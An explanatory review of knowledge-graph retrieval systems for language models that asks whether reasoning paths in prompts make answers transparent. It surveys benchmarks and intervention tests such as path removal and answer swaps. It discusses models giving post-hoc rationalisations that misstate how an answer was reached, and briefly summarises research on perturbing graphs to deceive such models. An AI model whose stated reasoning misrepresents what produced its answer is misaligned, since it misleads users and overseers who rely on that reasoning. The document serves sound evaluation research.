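# Do reasoning paths in prompts make a language model's answers more transparent, or only more convincing?

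## Reasoning paths in prompts and what is claimed for them

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples. Each triple links a subject to an object through a relation, as in (Paris, capital of, France). The subjects and objects are called entities. Freebase, a public graph that several standard question-answering tests draw on, holds around 126 million triples about 88 million entities.

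A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, stores its knowledge in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Facts end up spread through those weights with no record of where they came from. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can answer from its weights when the prompt supplies no facts. This knowledge becomes outdated and has gaps, which models often fill with fluent but false statements.

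Many systems now combine knowledge graphs with language models. A program looks up facts in a graph that bear on the user's question, writes them out as text and adds the text to the model's prompt. This is often called GraphRAG, after "retrieval-augmented generation". In its broad sense, the name covers any system that retrieves part of a knowledge graph and passes it to a language model as text. The people who build these systems usually promise that the model will get more answers right, and that readers will be able to see where an answer came from and so have a reason to trust it. Accuracy is easy to measure, and on the whole it does improve. The promise of transparency is less clear, partly because the builders mean several things by it at once.

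### One question, from graph to answer

Take the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" The program first has to match the word "Paris" to the right entity, the French city and not the one in Texas. Then it needs a route. A relation path is a sequence of relations with the entities left blank, here "capital of" followed by "currency". If the program starts at Paris and follows that path through the graph, it picks up two triples: (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro). Each triple is one hop, so this is a two-hop question. (These triples are an illustration. Real relation names in Freebase are uglier, along the lines of location.country.languages_spoken.)

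A language model reads text, so the program has to serialise the triples, or write them out in a line. It can write them as a chain (Paris → capital of → France → currency → euro), as bracketed triples or as ordinary sentences. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared the three formats on WebQSP, a set of questions that take one or two hops in Freebase. It got 76.2 per cent of answers right with bracketed triples and about 73 per cent with either of the others. Turning a triple into a sentence can also introduce an error. The paper's sample sentence for (Canberra, capital of, Australia) is "The capital of Canberra is Australia", which is false, although the triple is true.

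The program then builds the prompt. A typical one, from *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), starts with the instruction "Based on the reasoning paths, please answer the given question", followed by the paths and then the question. A second version also asks the model to explain why. The model might reply, "The euro. Paris is the capital of France, and France uses the euro."

Two texts in this exchange look like reasoning. The supplied path is the part of the input where the system wrote a chain of triples into the prompt, and anyone with access to the logs can see exactly what it was. The stated reasoning is whatever the model outputs along with its answer, such as a list of steps, a citation, a copy of the path, or a chain of thought (the step-by-step working that many models produce before giving an answer). The two often look nearly identical because the model copies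 from its prompt. Neither is a record of the computation that turned the prompt into the answer. The usual name for the supplied path in this literature is "reasoning path", which implies that the model will reason along it.

### Four systems and how they find a path

Luo and colleagues split the work into planning, retrieval and reasoning. Their model first reads only the question and writes three candidate relation paths as plans. For the Paris question, a good plan would be "capital of, then currency". A search then starts at Paris and collects every chain of triples that fits one of the plans, and the same model reads the chains and answers the question. To teach the planning step, they found the shortest paths in Freebase between the entity in each training question and its known answer, and trained the model to write those paths. They say the system produces "faithful and interpretable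 reasoning results".

They also put the design as an equation. With *a* for the answer, *q* for the question, *G* for the graph and *z* for a relation path,

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

The last factor is the planner's probability of proposing the path *z*, and the one before it is the probability of the answer once the model has read what *z* retrieved. The equation doesn't guarantee that answers depend on the paths, because it also holds when the model ignores them completely. In that case P(a | q, z, G) has the same value for every *z*, and since the probabilities of the plans add up to one, the sum reduces to the probability of the answer given the question alone. Training on correct answers doesn't prevent the model from ignoring the paths either, since it rewards a correct answer however the model got there.

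In Think-on-Graph, the model directs the search itself. The program fetches all the relations attached to Paris and prompts the model to score them and keep the three most useful. It then fetches the entities at the far end and has the model prune those too. After each round, the program has the model judge whether the triples so far are enough. If they aren't, the search goes one hop further, up to three hops. Sun and colleagues write that "Explicit, editable reasoning paths improve the explainability of the reasoning process of LLMs". But their prompts also let the model use knowledge from outside the path. The sufficiency check is whether the model can answer with the triples "and your knowledge", and the final prompt has it answer from "these triples and your own knowledge". On the Paris question, the search could stop after (Paris, capital of, France), since practically every model can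 already name France's currency. The user would then see a correct answer beside a path that never mentions a currency. If three hops turn up nothing sufficient, the model answers from parametric knowledge alone.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Paths-over-Graph*, search for longer paths that pass through every entity in the question. The model first guesses the whole chain, something like "Paris, capital of, country, currency, answer". The program gathers candidate paths from the surrounding graph, a small text-similarity model keeps the 80 that most resemble the guess, and the language model picks three of those. The authors write that "all paths are inherently logical and faithful". If the first search fails, a second phase asks the model to predict three answers, partly from its own knowledge, and then looks for paths in the graph that run through them. Because the model makes these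 predictions before the paths are found, a path can be a useful check on a prediction but can't be its source.

*PathMind*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (AAAI 2026), is the newest of the four. They argue that the earlier systems either feed the model too many irrelevant paths or call it too many times. Their program extracts the part of the graph within three hops of the question's entities. A graph neural network (a network that computes over nodes and links) then gives each entity a priority score, which combines a score for the route so far with an estimate for the rest of the route. The search keeps the three best entities at each step. They then fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model to answer from the selected paths and to prefer them over rejected ones. They promise "faithful and interpretable reasoning" guided by "important" paths. The network is trained to score entities by whether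 they are correct answers, so "important" describes paths that lead to answers in the graph and doesn't indicate which paths the language model uses.

Papers also repeat the claim when they cite earlier work. *Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) credits Reasoning on Graphs with "more transparent and interpretable reasoning" and says its own method offers "precise and interpretable guidance". Stricter designs, such as the one in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), let the model write only paths that exist in the graph.

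### What the papers offer as evidence

There is good evidence that reasoning paths in prompts improve accuracy. Luo and colleagues raised ChatGPT's score on WebQSP from 66.8 to 81.5 per cent by giving it paths from their planner. Sun and colleagues raised it from 62.2 per cent with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 76.2 per cent. Tan and colleagues report 93.9 per cent with GPT-3.5, and Liu and colleagues report 89.5 per cent with their fine-tuned model.

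For interpretability it is much thinner. Some of it consists of numbers that describe the search. To "evaluate the faithfulness" of their relation paths, Luo and colleagues count how often the retrieved chains contain a correct answer, and show that the count rises as the planner proposes more paths. That is a fair measure of retrieval. Sun and colleagues and Tan and colleagues take the questions their systems got right and compare the path with the reference query that comes with the benchmark:

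overlap = relations that the path and the reference query share ÷ relations in the reference query

If the reference for the Paris question has "capital of" and "currency", a path that contains both gets a score of 1, and a path that contains only one gets 0.5. Tan and colleagues report this score as reasoning faithfulness, although the formula doesn't measure whether or how the model used the path.

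It is also hard to see what result would have counted against the systems. Sun and colleagues found that on average 30 per cent of their correct answers came with a path identical to the reference, and 21 per cent with a path that had nothing in common with it. They interpret the 21 per cent as the discovery of new routes through the graph. Some of these paths may be new routes, but one would also expect correct answers with unrelated paths from a model that already knew the answers. They also estimate that roughly 20 per cent of their correct answers rest on the model's parametric knowledge alone, and that about another 7 per cent combine that knowledge with the graph. Tan and colleagues found that the model had to finish an incomplete path for up to 14 per cent of answers. These estimates are the most useful figures in the four papers for judging transparency, but they are probably too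 low, because an answer the model produced from memory when a complete path was in the prompt would presumably be counted as coming from the graph.

The rest is a few worked examples per paper. Liu and colleagues give three, one of which is a wrong answer, and commend another because its path is "consistent with human cognition". The best example comes from Sun and colleagues, who asked for the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The system answered "Bright House Field", an old name, and the path led to an outdated triple, which a user could then correct. Without the graph, the model had answered "Spectrum Field", the newer name, so the outdated triple seems to have changed the answer. However, this is only one question, chosen by Sun and colleagues themselves.

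For Reasoning on Graphs, Luo and colleagues took 2,000 training questions, gave ChatGPT each question's path and correct answer, had it write an explanation, and trained their own model on the results. So their model learned from explanations whose writer already knew the answer. A post-hoc rationalisation is stated reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already reached for other reasons. This training doesn't prove that the finished model rationalises, but the model learns to write good justifications whether or not it does.

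### Two meanings of "faithful"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "faithful", which in the graph literature usually means that the path exists in the graph. Luo and colleagues formally define a relation path as a faithful plan for a question if some chain of triples in the graph follows it from an entity in the question to the answer. If the graph had the necessary triples, Paris → twinned with → Rome → currency → euro would be a faithful plan for the Paris question under this definition, even though it reaches the right answer for a reason unrelated to the question.

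Researchers who study how to interpret models use "faithful" differently from the graph literature. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". It distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. If the facts in the stated reasoning occur in the graph or in the supplied text, a clearer word for that is "grounded", which leaves "faithful" for reasoning that reflects what actually produced the answer.

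They have a practical worry about confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to suspect it. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, although the highlights show nothing about how the model decided.

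Jacovi and Goldberg draw rules from this for testing faithfulness, and the graph papers break most of them. Under these rules, people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because they can only judge plausibility that way, so being "consistent with human cognition" is not evidence of faithfulness. Tests should not rely on correct answers written by humans, because an explanation can be faithful whether the answer is right or wrong. This counts against measuring faithfulness by overlap with a reference query. A design said to be inherently interpretable has to pass the same tests as any other, so "inherently logical and faithful" is a hypothesis. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they want measures of degree that help people decide when an explanation is faithful enough for a given task.

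### Four properties to test separately

"Transparent" is no better defined than "faithful". When someone says that a supplied path makes an answer transparent, the claim could be any of these:

1. Traceability: each fact shown can be traced to a source.
2. Support: the facts are true, and together they support the answer.
3. Dependence: the answer depends on those facts.
4. Completeness: nothing that mattered to the answer is left out.

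Graph systems do best on traceability, which a program can check by looking up each triple, but traceability guarantees little else. One of Tan and colleagues' showcase examples asks which European Union country bordering Germany contains the Lejre Municipality. The model's answer, Denmark, is right, but its explanation for why Denmark borders Germany is that Eurasia contains both countries. The same reasoning would imply that Portugal borders Germany. Luo and colleagues include a similar case among their examples of "faithful and interpretable" reasoning. Their model correctly gives Louisiana's time zone as Central, but its explanation is that Louisiana is in the United States and the United States is in the Central Time Zone, which is true of only part of the country.

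An incomplete explanation is harder to notice. In another of Luo and colleagues' examples, the question is which stadium is home to the team that won the 1946 World Series. The prompt contained two paths. Both ran from the World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then along the same "arena stadium" relation, one to Busch Stadium and the other to Roger Dean Stadium. The model chose Busch Stadium, which the benchmark counts as correct, and cited the path that ends there. Luo and colleagues call this faithful reasoning. But the two paths differ only in their last entity, so the cited path can't explain why the model chose one over the other. The explanation leaves out whatever decided it, perhaps the model's parametric knowledge or the order of the paths in the prompt.

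Dependence is the property that a reader cannot see in the output. In the Paris example, the prompt contains (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro), and the model answers "the euro" and repeats the two triples as its reasons. Both triples are in the graph, both are true, and the answer follows from them, so the answer has traceability and support. If we delete the path and ask again, almost any model will still say "the euro". If we restore the path with the second triple changed to (France, currency, yen) and the model still says "the euro", then the supplied path did not affect the answer, and the explanation in the first run was very likely a post-hoc rationalisation. A model that did work from the path would have written exactly the same explanation.

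An intervention is a deliberate change of this kind to one input, sentence or internal state. Learning anything from it requires a matched control, a comparison run that is identical except for the one thing under test. Even with a control, deleting the triple can fail to show whether the model was using it. If the model can reach "the euro" from either the prompt or its weights, it will still give that answer after the deletion, whether or not it had been using the prompt. Changing the triple is more informative because the prompt and the weights then support different answers.

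The Paris question is deliberately easy, but the benchmarks contain plenty of questions like it. In Luo and colleagues' runs, ChatGPT answered 66.8 per cent of WebQSP questions correctly without paths and 81.5 per cent with them. These figures add up to 148, so it must have answered at least 48 per cent of the questions correctly both times, or about three fifths of those it got right with paths. For those questions, a correct answer with a correct path beside it is no evidence that the path had any effect. Luo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report that accuracy drops when random paths replace well-chosen ones, which shows that models react to what is in the prompt but doesn't show which individual answers came from it.

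Whether the answer depends on the path hardly matters for Paris, because the answer is right anyway. It matters more for the same question about Zagreb. Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro in 2023, and a model that learned mostly from older text may still have the kuna in its weights. The main practical argument for keeping facts in a graph is that someone can correct one triple and the answers will change with it, but this works only if the answers depend on the path.

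## Testing whether the answer depends on the supplied path

A developer can test whether an answer depends on the supplied path by changing the prompt, without looking inside the model. The most difficult part is designing the controls, because two nearly identical prompts can produce very different scores for reasons unrelated to the graph.

### The procedure

Suppose a system gets the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Zagreb?" It finds (Zagreb, capital of, Croatia) and (Croatia, currency, euro), and puts them in the prompt with forty other triples about Zagreb and Croatia. The test then goes like this:

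1. Run the same prompt with no facts. Keep the instructions word for word and write "No facts are available" where the triples were. Whatever the model gets right here, it can get right from parametric knowledge.
2. Remove the path. Delete the two triples that lead to the answer and leave the other forty in place.
3. Replace the path with an unrelated one. Put in two triples from some other question, say about the director of a film. The prompt is now as long as it was at the start, so its length can't explain a change in the answer.
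4. Swap the answer entity for a false one. Change "euro" to "yen" everywhere in the prompt. Then record whether the model answers "yen", answers "euro", gives some other answer or declines.
5. Split the results. Report the questions that the model got right in step 1 separately from the ones it got wrong.

The swap in step 4 is the most informative test for questions whose answers the model already knows, as in the Paris example. It is also the closest to what the owner of a knowledge graph wants to know, because correcting a triple is the same kind of swap, except that it inserts a true entity instead of a false one.

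Each step needs a matched control. Models often give different answers to an identical prompt, so one control is to run the original prompt twice to see how often the answer changes by itself. If deleting two triples from the path changes the answer, a second control is to check that deleting two others doesn't. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built this second control into a test. They deleted the same share of each question's triples (30 per cent in their main comparison) at random, around the entity in the question, by relation type, or around the answer. Deletions around the answer did the most damage. Deletions around the question's entity often made no difference and sometimes helped. A developer's claim that a system copes well with missing facts therefore depends heavily on which facts were missing.

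### A hundred invented questions

Imagine a benchmark of 100 questions, 80 of which the model can answer unaided. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Known questions (80) | Unknown questions (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts: right | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Correct path: right | 78 | 18 | 96 |
| Path removed: right | 78 | 1 | 79 |
| Unrelated path: right | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| Swapped path: still gives the true answer | 30 | 0 | 30 |
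| Swapped path: gives the false answer | 46 | 18 | 64 |

In the last column, removing the path lowers accuracy by 17 points, from 96 to 79. On the 20 questions the model didn't know, the number of correct answers fell from 18 to 1, so those answers depended almost completely on the path. From the pooled figure alone, a developer could report that the system keeps over 80 per cent of its accuracy without the path, and a critic could reply that the path hardly matters. But the pooled figure mostly reflects the mix of questions. With 95 known questions and 5 unknown ones, the same model behaving the same way would lose only about 4 points.

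Removing the path from the known questions did not change the totals, but the swap showed that the path could still influence the model's answers. On 46 of the 80 questions, the model replaced the correct answer with the false one from the prompt. On another 30 it kept the correct answer, and correcting the graph would presumably not have changed those answers either.

### What the model already knew

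Real benchmarks can hide the graph's effect completely when a model already knows the answers. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, gave four OpenAI models facts from PrimeKG, a public medical graph, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The graph changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction, for both weak and strong models, even though the program returned something for 82 per cent of its graph queries.

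They then combined known and unknown facts in one benchmark, with 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease and 80 facts about drugs and diseases that they had made up. On the textbook facts, all four models scored 100 per cent with or without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored 100 per cent with the graph and between 22.5 and 32.5 per cent without it, about what guessing among four options would give. The graph, the program and the models were the same for both groups, so the obvious explanation for the difference is whether the models already knew the facts.

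Dates can't replace the no-facts run, because a model can sometimes guess a fact that is newer than its training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried using dates with 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training, and the models still picked the right drug about 84 per cent of the time. Drug names follow a naming system, so a name can hint at what the drug treats. A name that ends in "-penem", for example, suggests an antibiotic and so an infection. The name pivekimab sunirine gives no hint that the drug treats a rare blood cancer, and the models got it right once in twelve attempts. The sorting should therefore rest on what the model does without the facts, although this isn't perfect either, since a model that guesses among four options will get a quarter of the answers right by luck.

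Small samples can also make these tests misleading. In a pilot with eight questions, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that the graph raised the weakest model's score by 25 points and lowered the strongest model's by 12.5, but this pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to generate new test questions and discard any that a model can answer without retrieval, because such questions make weak retrievers look as good as strong ones. That is sensible for comparing retrievers. For judging a claim of transparency, I think it is better to keep these questions and report their results separately, since they are the ones where a supplied path is most likely to have no effect on the answer.

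### Keeping the path and changing the rest

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) has the most thorough set of controls for text prompts. Canedo put 125 questions to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 16 experiments totalling 30,841 trials. For each question, Canedo used the benchmark's reference query to build a set of 50 facts, or triples, from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. This made it clear which triples formed the path to the answer and which were only nearby.

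The score is F1, which gives partial credit for partly matching answers. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of words in the reference answer that the model produced, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Busch Stadium" and the model writes "Busch Memorial Stadium", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, and an answer with no words in common scores 0.

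In one experiment, Canedo kept the path and replaced everything else with triples from an unrelated question. F1 changed by +0.003 from 0.579 (95 per cent interval −0.019 to +0.031). This result is ambiguous by itself, because a model that ignored the prompt would also show no change. But the change was also small (+0.015) on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph, where they had to get the answer from the prompt. So irrelevant facts around a path seem to do little harm, at least within the range of this experiment. It covered four of the six models, and because the paths averaged 23 triples, even the worst prompts were only about half irrelevant. The models did cite slightly more triples that weren't in the prompt, which is a problem for tests of the individual facts an answer cites.

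### Taking the path away

Canedo then replaced the whole set of triples with the set for a different question, and did this under two prompts. The strict prompt tells the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the triples it used. The permissive prompt invites it to combine the facts with its own knowledge. F1 came out as follows:

| Triples in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
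|---|---|---|
| For this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | not run |

Under the strict prompt, the models mostly declined to answer when the path was missing. That is good news for systems that use such an instruction, because users will mostly get an answer only when the right facts are in the prompt. But the refusals don't show that the model takes its answer from those facts. It could check that the prompt contains something suitable and then answer from memory, and only swapping in a different path would reveal this.

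Under the permissive prompt, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231 with the wrong graph, and nearly all of the remaining 0.231 came from memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions the model could already answer unaided and 0.006 on the others, so the models depended almost entirely on the graph when they did not already know the answer. A company whose graph holds internal records that no model has seen in training should expect an F1 closer to 0.006 when the graph is wrong.

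The same drop includes the loss of the right facts, so it doesn't measure how much a wrong graph interferes with what the model knows. Measuring that would require comparing a wrong graph with no graph under the same prompt. Canedo didn't run the permissive prompt without facts. The only run without facts asked the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. F1 was 0.068 lower with the wrong graph than in that run, but the different instruction could account for some or all of this. The results also varied by model. GPT-5 did better with a wrong graph than with none (0.387 against 0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

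An older study, *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024), replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the entities in each question's graph with random ones. On 2,000 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, a benchmark over Wikidata, ChatGPT's accuracy fell steadily from 50.6 to 17.6 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent it scored with no triples. This is compatible with Canedo's finding that irrelevant triples are harmless, because Dai and colleagues replaced entities anywhere in the graph, including on the path, whereas Canedo left the path alone.

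Their stranger result came from deleting every path to the answer and keeping only the surrounding triples. ChatGPT still scored 27.5 per cent on LC-QuAD 2.0, compared with 16.4 per cent without triples, and 30.1 against 15.8 on another benchmark. Dai and colleagues suggest that related facts "stimulate" the model's thinking. But the surrounding triples may just narrow down the plausible answers, or a model may guess less often when it is given no facts. Vicuna 7B, a small model they also tested, got 18.4 per cent right with the surrounding triples and only 2.6 per cent with none, which looks to me more like a failure to guess than a complete lack of knowledge. Whichever explanation is right, accuracy can rise when the graph contains no path to the answer, so a gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the model followed a path.

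### Two comparisons that went wrong

Canedo's paper is also useful for its mistakes, which are easy to repeat. Canedo retracted an early interpretation that long chains of triples interfere with reasoning. It was based on an initial comparison in which F1 was lower with the graph, by 0.082 on three-hop questions and 0.338 on four-hop ones.

The runs with and without a graph had different instructions. Those with a graph used the strict prompt, which told the model to use only the supplied facts. For those without one, Canedo had removed the facts and also that instruction, which seemed pointless without them, so the model was free to answer from memory. With no facts in the prompt, F1 was 0.035 under the strict instruction and 0.299 when the model could answer to the best of its knowledge. When both sets of runs used the strict prompt, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 on three-hop questions.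 On four-hop questions the estimated gain was 0.147, but there were only 12 of them and the effect was not statistically significant.

Graphs may still hurt in some cases, despite the retraction. When the model could use its own knowledge in both conditions, it scored 0.425 with a graph and 0.545 without one on the four-hop questions. But the instructions differed between the conditions, and only 4 of those 12 questions had a complete answer in their triples. For one of the 12, about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, retrieval failed and returned triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Alex Salmond and the racing driver Jenson Button.

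Using the same strict prompt with and without the graph can hide what the models already know. On one-hop questions, the graph raised F1 from 0.014 to 0.823 under this prompt, but the models may have known many of the answers and followed the instruction not to use them. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found no gain on known facts because their models were free to answer from memory. The matched strict prompt is the right control for testing whether answers depend on the graph. Measuring how much the graph adds to what the model could do anyway requires a baseline in which the model may use everything it knows. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can make the graph look essential or redundant.

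The second failed comparison tested whether the strict instruction makes answers worse when the graph is correct. This matters in practice because a developer might accept a few more errors in return for answers that stick to the path. The strict prompt requires a line that starts with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt lets the model write freely. The scoring program looked for that line first and read the free text if it found none. The strict instruction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 with this fallback on, but to raise it by 0.039 when the same responses were scored with the fallback off. Both differences were statistically significant.

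Canedo concluded that the experiment could not measure the effect, and I agree. More questions wouldn't help, because all 76 responses that the fallback recovered came from the permissive prompt. Fixing this would require demanding the same output format under both prompts and checking the scorer by hand on both. Any test that changes the instructions and compares scores should do the same. The comparisons within one prompt, including the drop from 0.627 to 0.231, don't have this problem.

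### When the graph contradicts memory

None of Canedo's experiments swapped the answer for a false one. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, did this on a larger scale. GRACE is a benchmark of 4,028 questions, each with five versions of its graph, and its running example happens to be the Paris currency question:

- In the intact version, the path leads from Paris to France to the euro, and the expected answer is the euro.
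- In the broken version, a triple on the path is missing. The expected answer is "Insufficient information to answer".
- Two versions keep the path and add distractions, either entities of the same type as the answer (the French franc, as a former currency) or very well-connected entities such as Europe. The expected answer is still the euro.
- In the swapped version, the French franc takes the place of the euro, and the expected answer is the French franc.

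The model gets the same four options each time: the true answer, the swapped-in answer, "insufficient information" and one more wrong entity. Keeping the question and options fixed is a good design because the question's difficulty can't explain a difference between two versions.

Pham and colleagues ran the tests with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model of moderate size. When they gave it all the triples, it scored 62.8 per cent on intact graphs and 55.4 per cent on broken ones, where the correct response was to say that the information was insufficient. Most of its failures on broken graphs presumably came from picking an answer anyway. In a separate run that always retrieved facts from the supplied graph, it scored 60.9 per cent on intact graphs and 42.4 per cent on swapped ones, where scoring required following the graph against the truth.

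An open-answer version of the same benchmark suggests that models seldom answer from memory when the supplied graph contradicts it, whereas the previous result would suggest that they often do. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, had the same Qwen model write its own answers and scored them against the real world. For questions the model could answer correctly without any context, they supplied a graph with a wrong answer entity and a prompt saying that neither the graph nor the model's knowledge was automatically authoritative. The model was right only 8.2 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, 12.0 per cent.

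The two studies measure different things on different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but I suspect much of the gap comes from the format. A multiple-choice prompt includes the true answer among its options, which makes it easy for the model to recognise and keep, while the only candidate in an open-ended prompt is the false one. Most real systems produce open answers, so the multiple-choice scores probably understate how far a model will follow a wrong graph.

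A model that doesn't give the right answer may have given a wrong one or declined to answer. In Pham and Tran's tests, Qwen's percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones was −63.9 across all questions with a wrong graph, so it answered at least 63.9 per cent of them wrongly. On the known questions, Llama gave a wrong answer for only about 20 per cent of the wrong graphs and mostly declined to answer. Both models' answers depended on the graph, but a user would much rather have a model decline than answer wrongly, so step 4 should record refusals separately.

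The models had not lost their own knowledge either. Pham and Tran had each model write that knowledge down as short notes, with the graph's facts supplied, and then use the notes in answering. With this method, Qwen answered 67.0 per cent of the same cases correctly, and Llama 32.2 per cent.

Whether following the graph is a good thing depends on how often the graph is right. Pham and Tran put this as a formula. Let π be the share of graphs that contain the right answer, and score a system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. If a system has a fixed way of choosing between graph and memory, its overall score S is

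S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score when every graph is right and S(0) its score when every graph is wrong. With Qwen, methods that follow the graph scored between 64 and 72 on right graphs and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Take a system with +68 and −65. If 90 per cent of the graphs are right it scores about 55, and if half of them are right it scores about 2. A method that ignored the graph would have a flat line instead, better at one end and worse at the other.

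The size of the disagreement between the model and the graph doesn't show which is mistaken. AdaCAD, a technique included in several of the comparisons, measures how much the graph shifts the model's next-word probabilities and then boosts the words that the graph made more likely. With Llama, it raised the score on intact graphs from 55.7 to 66.8. But on wrong graphs where the model knew the answer, it raised the rate of wrong answers from 20 to 70 per cent, largely by turning refusals into errors. I expect any method that simply makes answers depend more strongly on the supplied path to have a similar problem when the path is wrong.

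Some of the swaps in these experiments were implausible. When the program that built the benchmark had no better candidate, it used "George Washington", making him the false answer in 101 of 675 wrong graphs. In one of them he is a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Qwen scored lower on the George Washington cases than on the rest (−73.3 against −61.7), even though a model could reject an answer like that as absurd without knowing the true one. Anyone building such a test should still choose false answers of the right type and check whether models score differently on any implausible ones.

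### Declining to answer when the path is broken

The broken graphs in GRACE test whether a model withholds an answer when the path doesn't reach one, which matters for any system that displays its path. Pham and colleagues first trained a small network to mark which triples were relevant to the question, and added its marks to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 62.8 to 69.0 per cent on intact graphs but fell from 55.4 to 47.4 per cent on broken ones. With one triple missing, the remaining ones were still relevant, and marking them seems to have made the model more likely to answer.

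They then added an abstention gate. The network reads the question and all the triples and produces a support score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the system returns "insufficient information" without calling the language model. Otherwise the model answers as before. They trained the gate on pairs of intact and broken graphs for the same question, and set the threshold using a separate set of 300 questions. With the gate, accuracy on broken graphs rose to 67.85 per cent, from 55.41 per cent for the model with the plain graph, and accuracy on intact graphs stayed at 69.0 per cent. The gate also rejected some good graphs. When the graph contained distractors of the same type as the answer, accuracy was 60.1 per cent with the gate, compared with 62.1 per cent for the plain graph.

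Several features of the test limit what can be concluded from the 67.85. About 99 per cent of the broken graphs contained an entity called "Unknown", and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have exploited this. A gate that had learned to spot that word would do well here but fail on a real graph, where a missing fact usually leaves no marker. The multiple-choice format also always lists "insufficient information" as an option, a hint that most users' questions don't contain. The benchmark also counts "the euro" as wrong when the graph is broken, even though it is true. According to Pham and Tran, the multiple-choice version shares their prompt's policy of weighing the graph and the model's own knowledge, so a model that answers from memory may be following instructions.

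A score on broken graphs is also uninformative without the score on intact graphs, because a system that always declined to answer would get 100 per cent on broken ones. One comparison system, a retriever that looks for connected sets of facts, scored 69.9 per cent on broken graphs, slightly better than the gate, but only 31.3 per cent on intact ones.

Even if the gate blocked every answer that the graph doesn't support, the language model could still produce the supported answers from memory.

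### Scrambled graphs before text prompts

Before GraphRAG existed, researchers had already corrupted graphs to see whether a model's answers changed. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (ICLR 2021), Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested models that answered multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts. They trained each model on the real graph, froze it, and then altered every triple in the graph. They swapped relations between triples, substituted the least plausible relation, reconnected triples to random entities, or deleted all but ten triples. They also trained a program to choose replacement relations that made the graph as senseless as possible while keeping the model's accuracy high.

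On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, altering the graph made little difference. The two models scored 66.8 and 68.0 per cent with the real graph and 62.0 per cent without one. With the altered graphs they scored between 66.6 and 67.7 per cent, and even deleting nearly everything in the graph lowered the scores by at most 0.4 points. Two recommender systems also tolerated scrambled relations, but deleting the triples removed their benefit from the graph.

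CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions, was the exception. The real graph raised accuracy from 53.4 to about 57 per cent, and the simple alterations brought it back to 53.4 or slightly below. Deletion did worst, at 52.2 and 51.0 per cent. Only the trained program kept much of the gain, with 55.2 and 55.5 per cent. It was trained to find nonsensical graphs that kept the model's accuracy up, so its success shows that such graphs exist, not that any scrambled graph would work. People sometimes cite this paper as proof that models ignore their graphs, but that claim is too strong for CommonsenseQA.

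The models could also display, as an explanation, the path they had weighted most heavily. Raman and colleagues took 30 questions that one model had answered correctly and asked three people to rate these paths from 0 to 1. Paths from the real graph scored about 0.36 for readability on both benchmarks. For usability, meaning whether the path was relevant to the question and answer, they scored 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. The sample was small and the raters agreed only slightly, but this is unlikely to explain ratings this low. The ratings measure how plausible the paths are, and a different kind of study would be needed to measure how a path affects a reader's trust.

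These models used their graphs very differently from a chatbot with triples in its prompt. One component turned the question and a candidate answer into a list of numbers, a graph encoder turned the relevant part of the graph into another list, and a small classifier used both lists to score the candidate. The model chose the candidate with the highest score. A graph encoder can be useful in this design without representing what any triple means. *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) reports in its abstract that a very simple module that does little more than count outperformed all existing graph encoders on both benchmarks. If the number of links between a question and a candidate is already a good clue to the answer, mislabelling those links may not lower accuracy.

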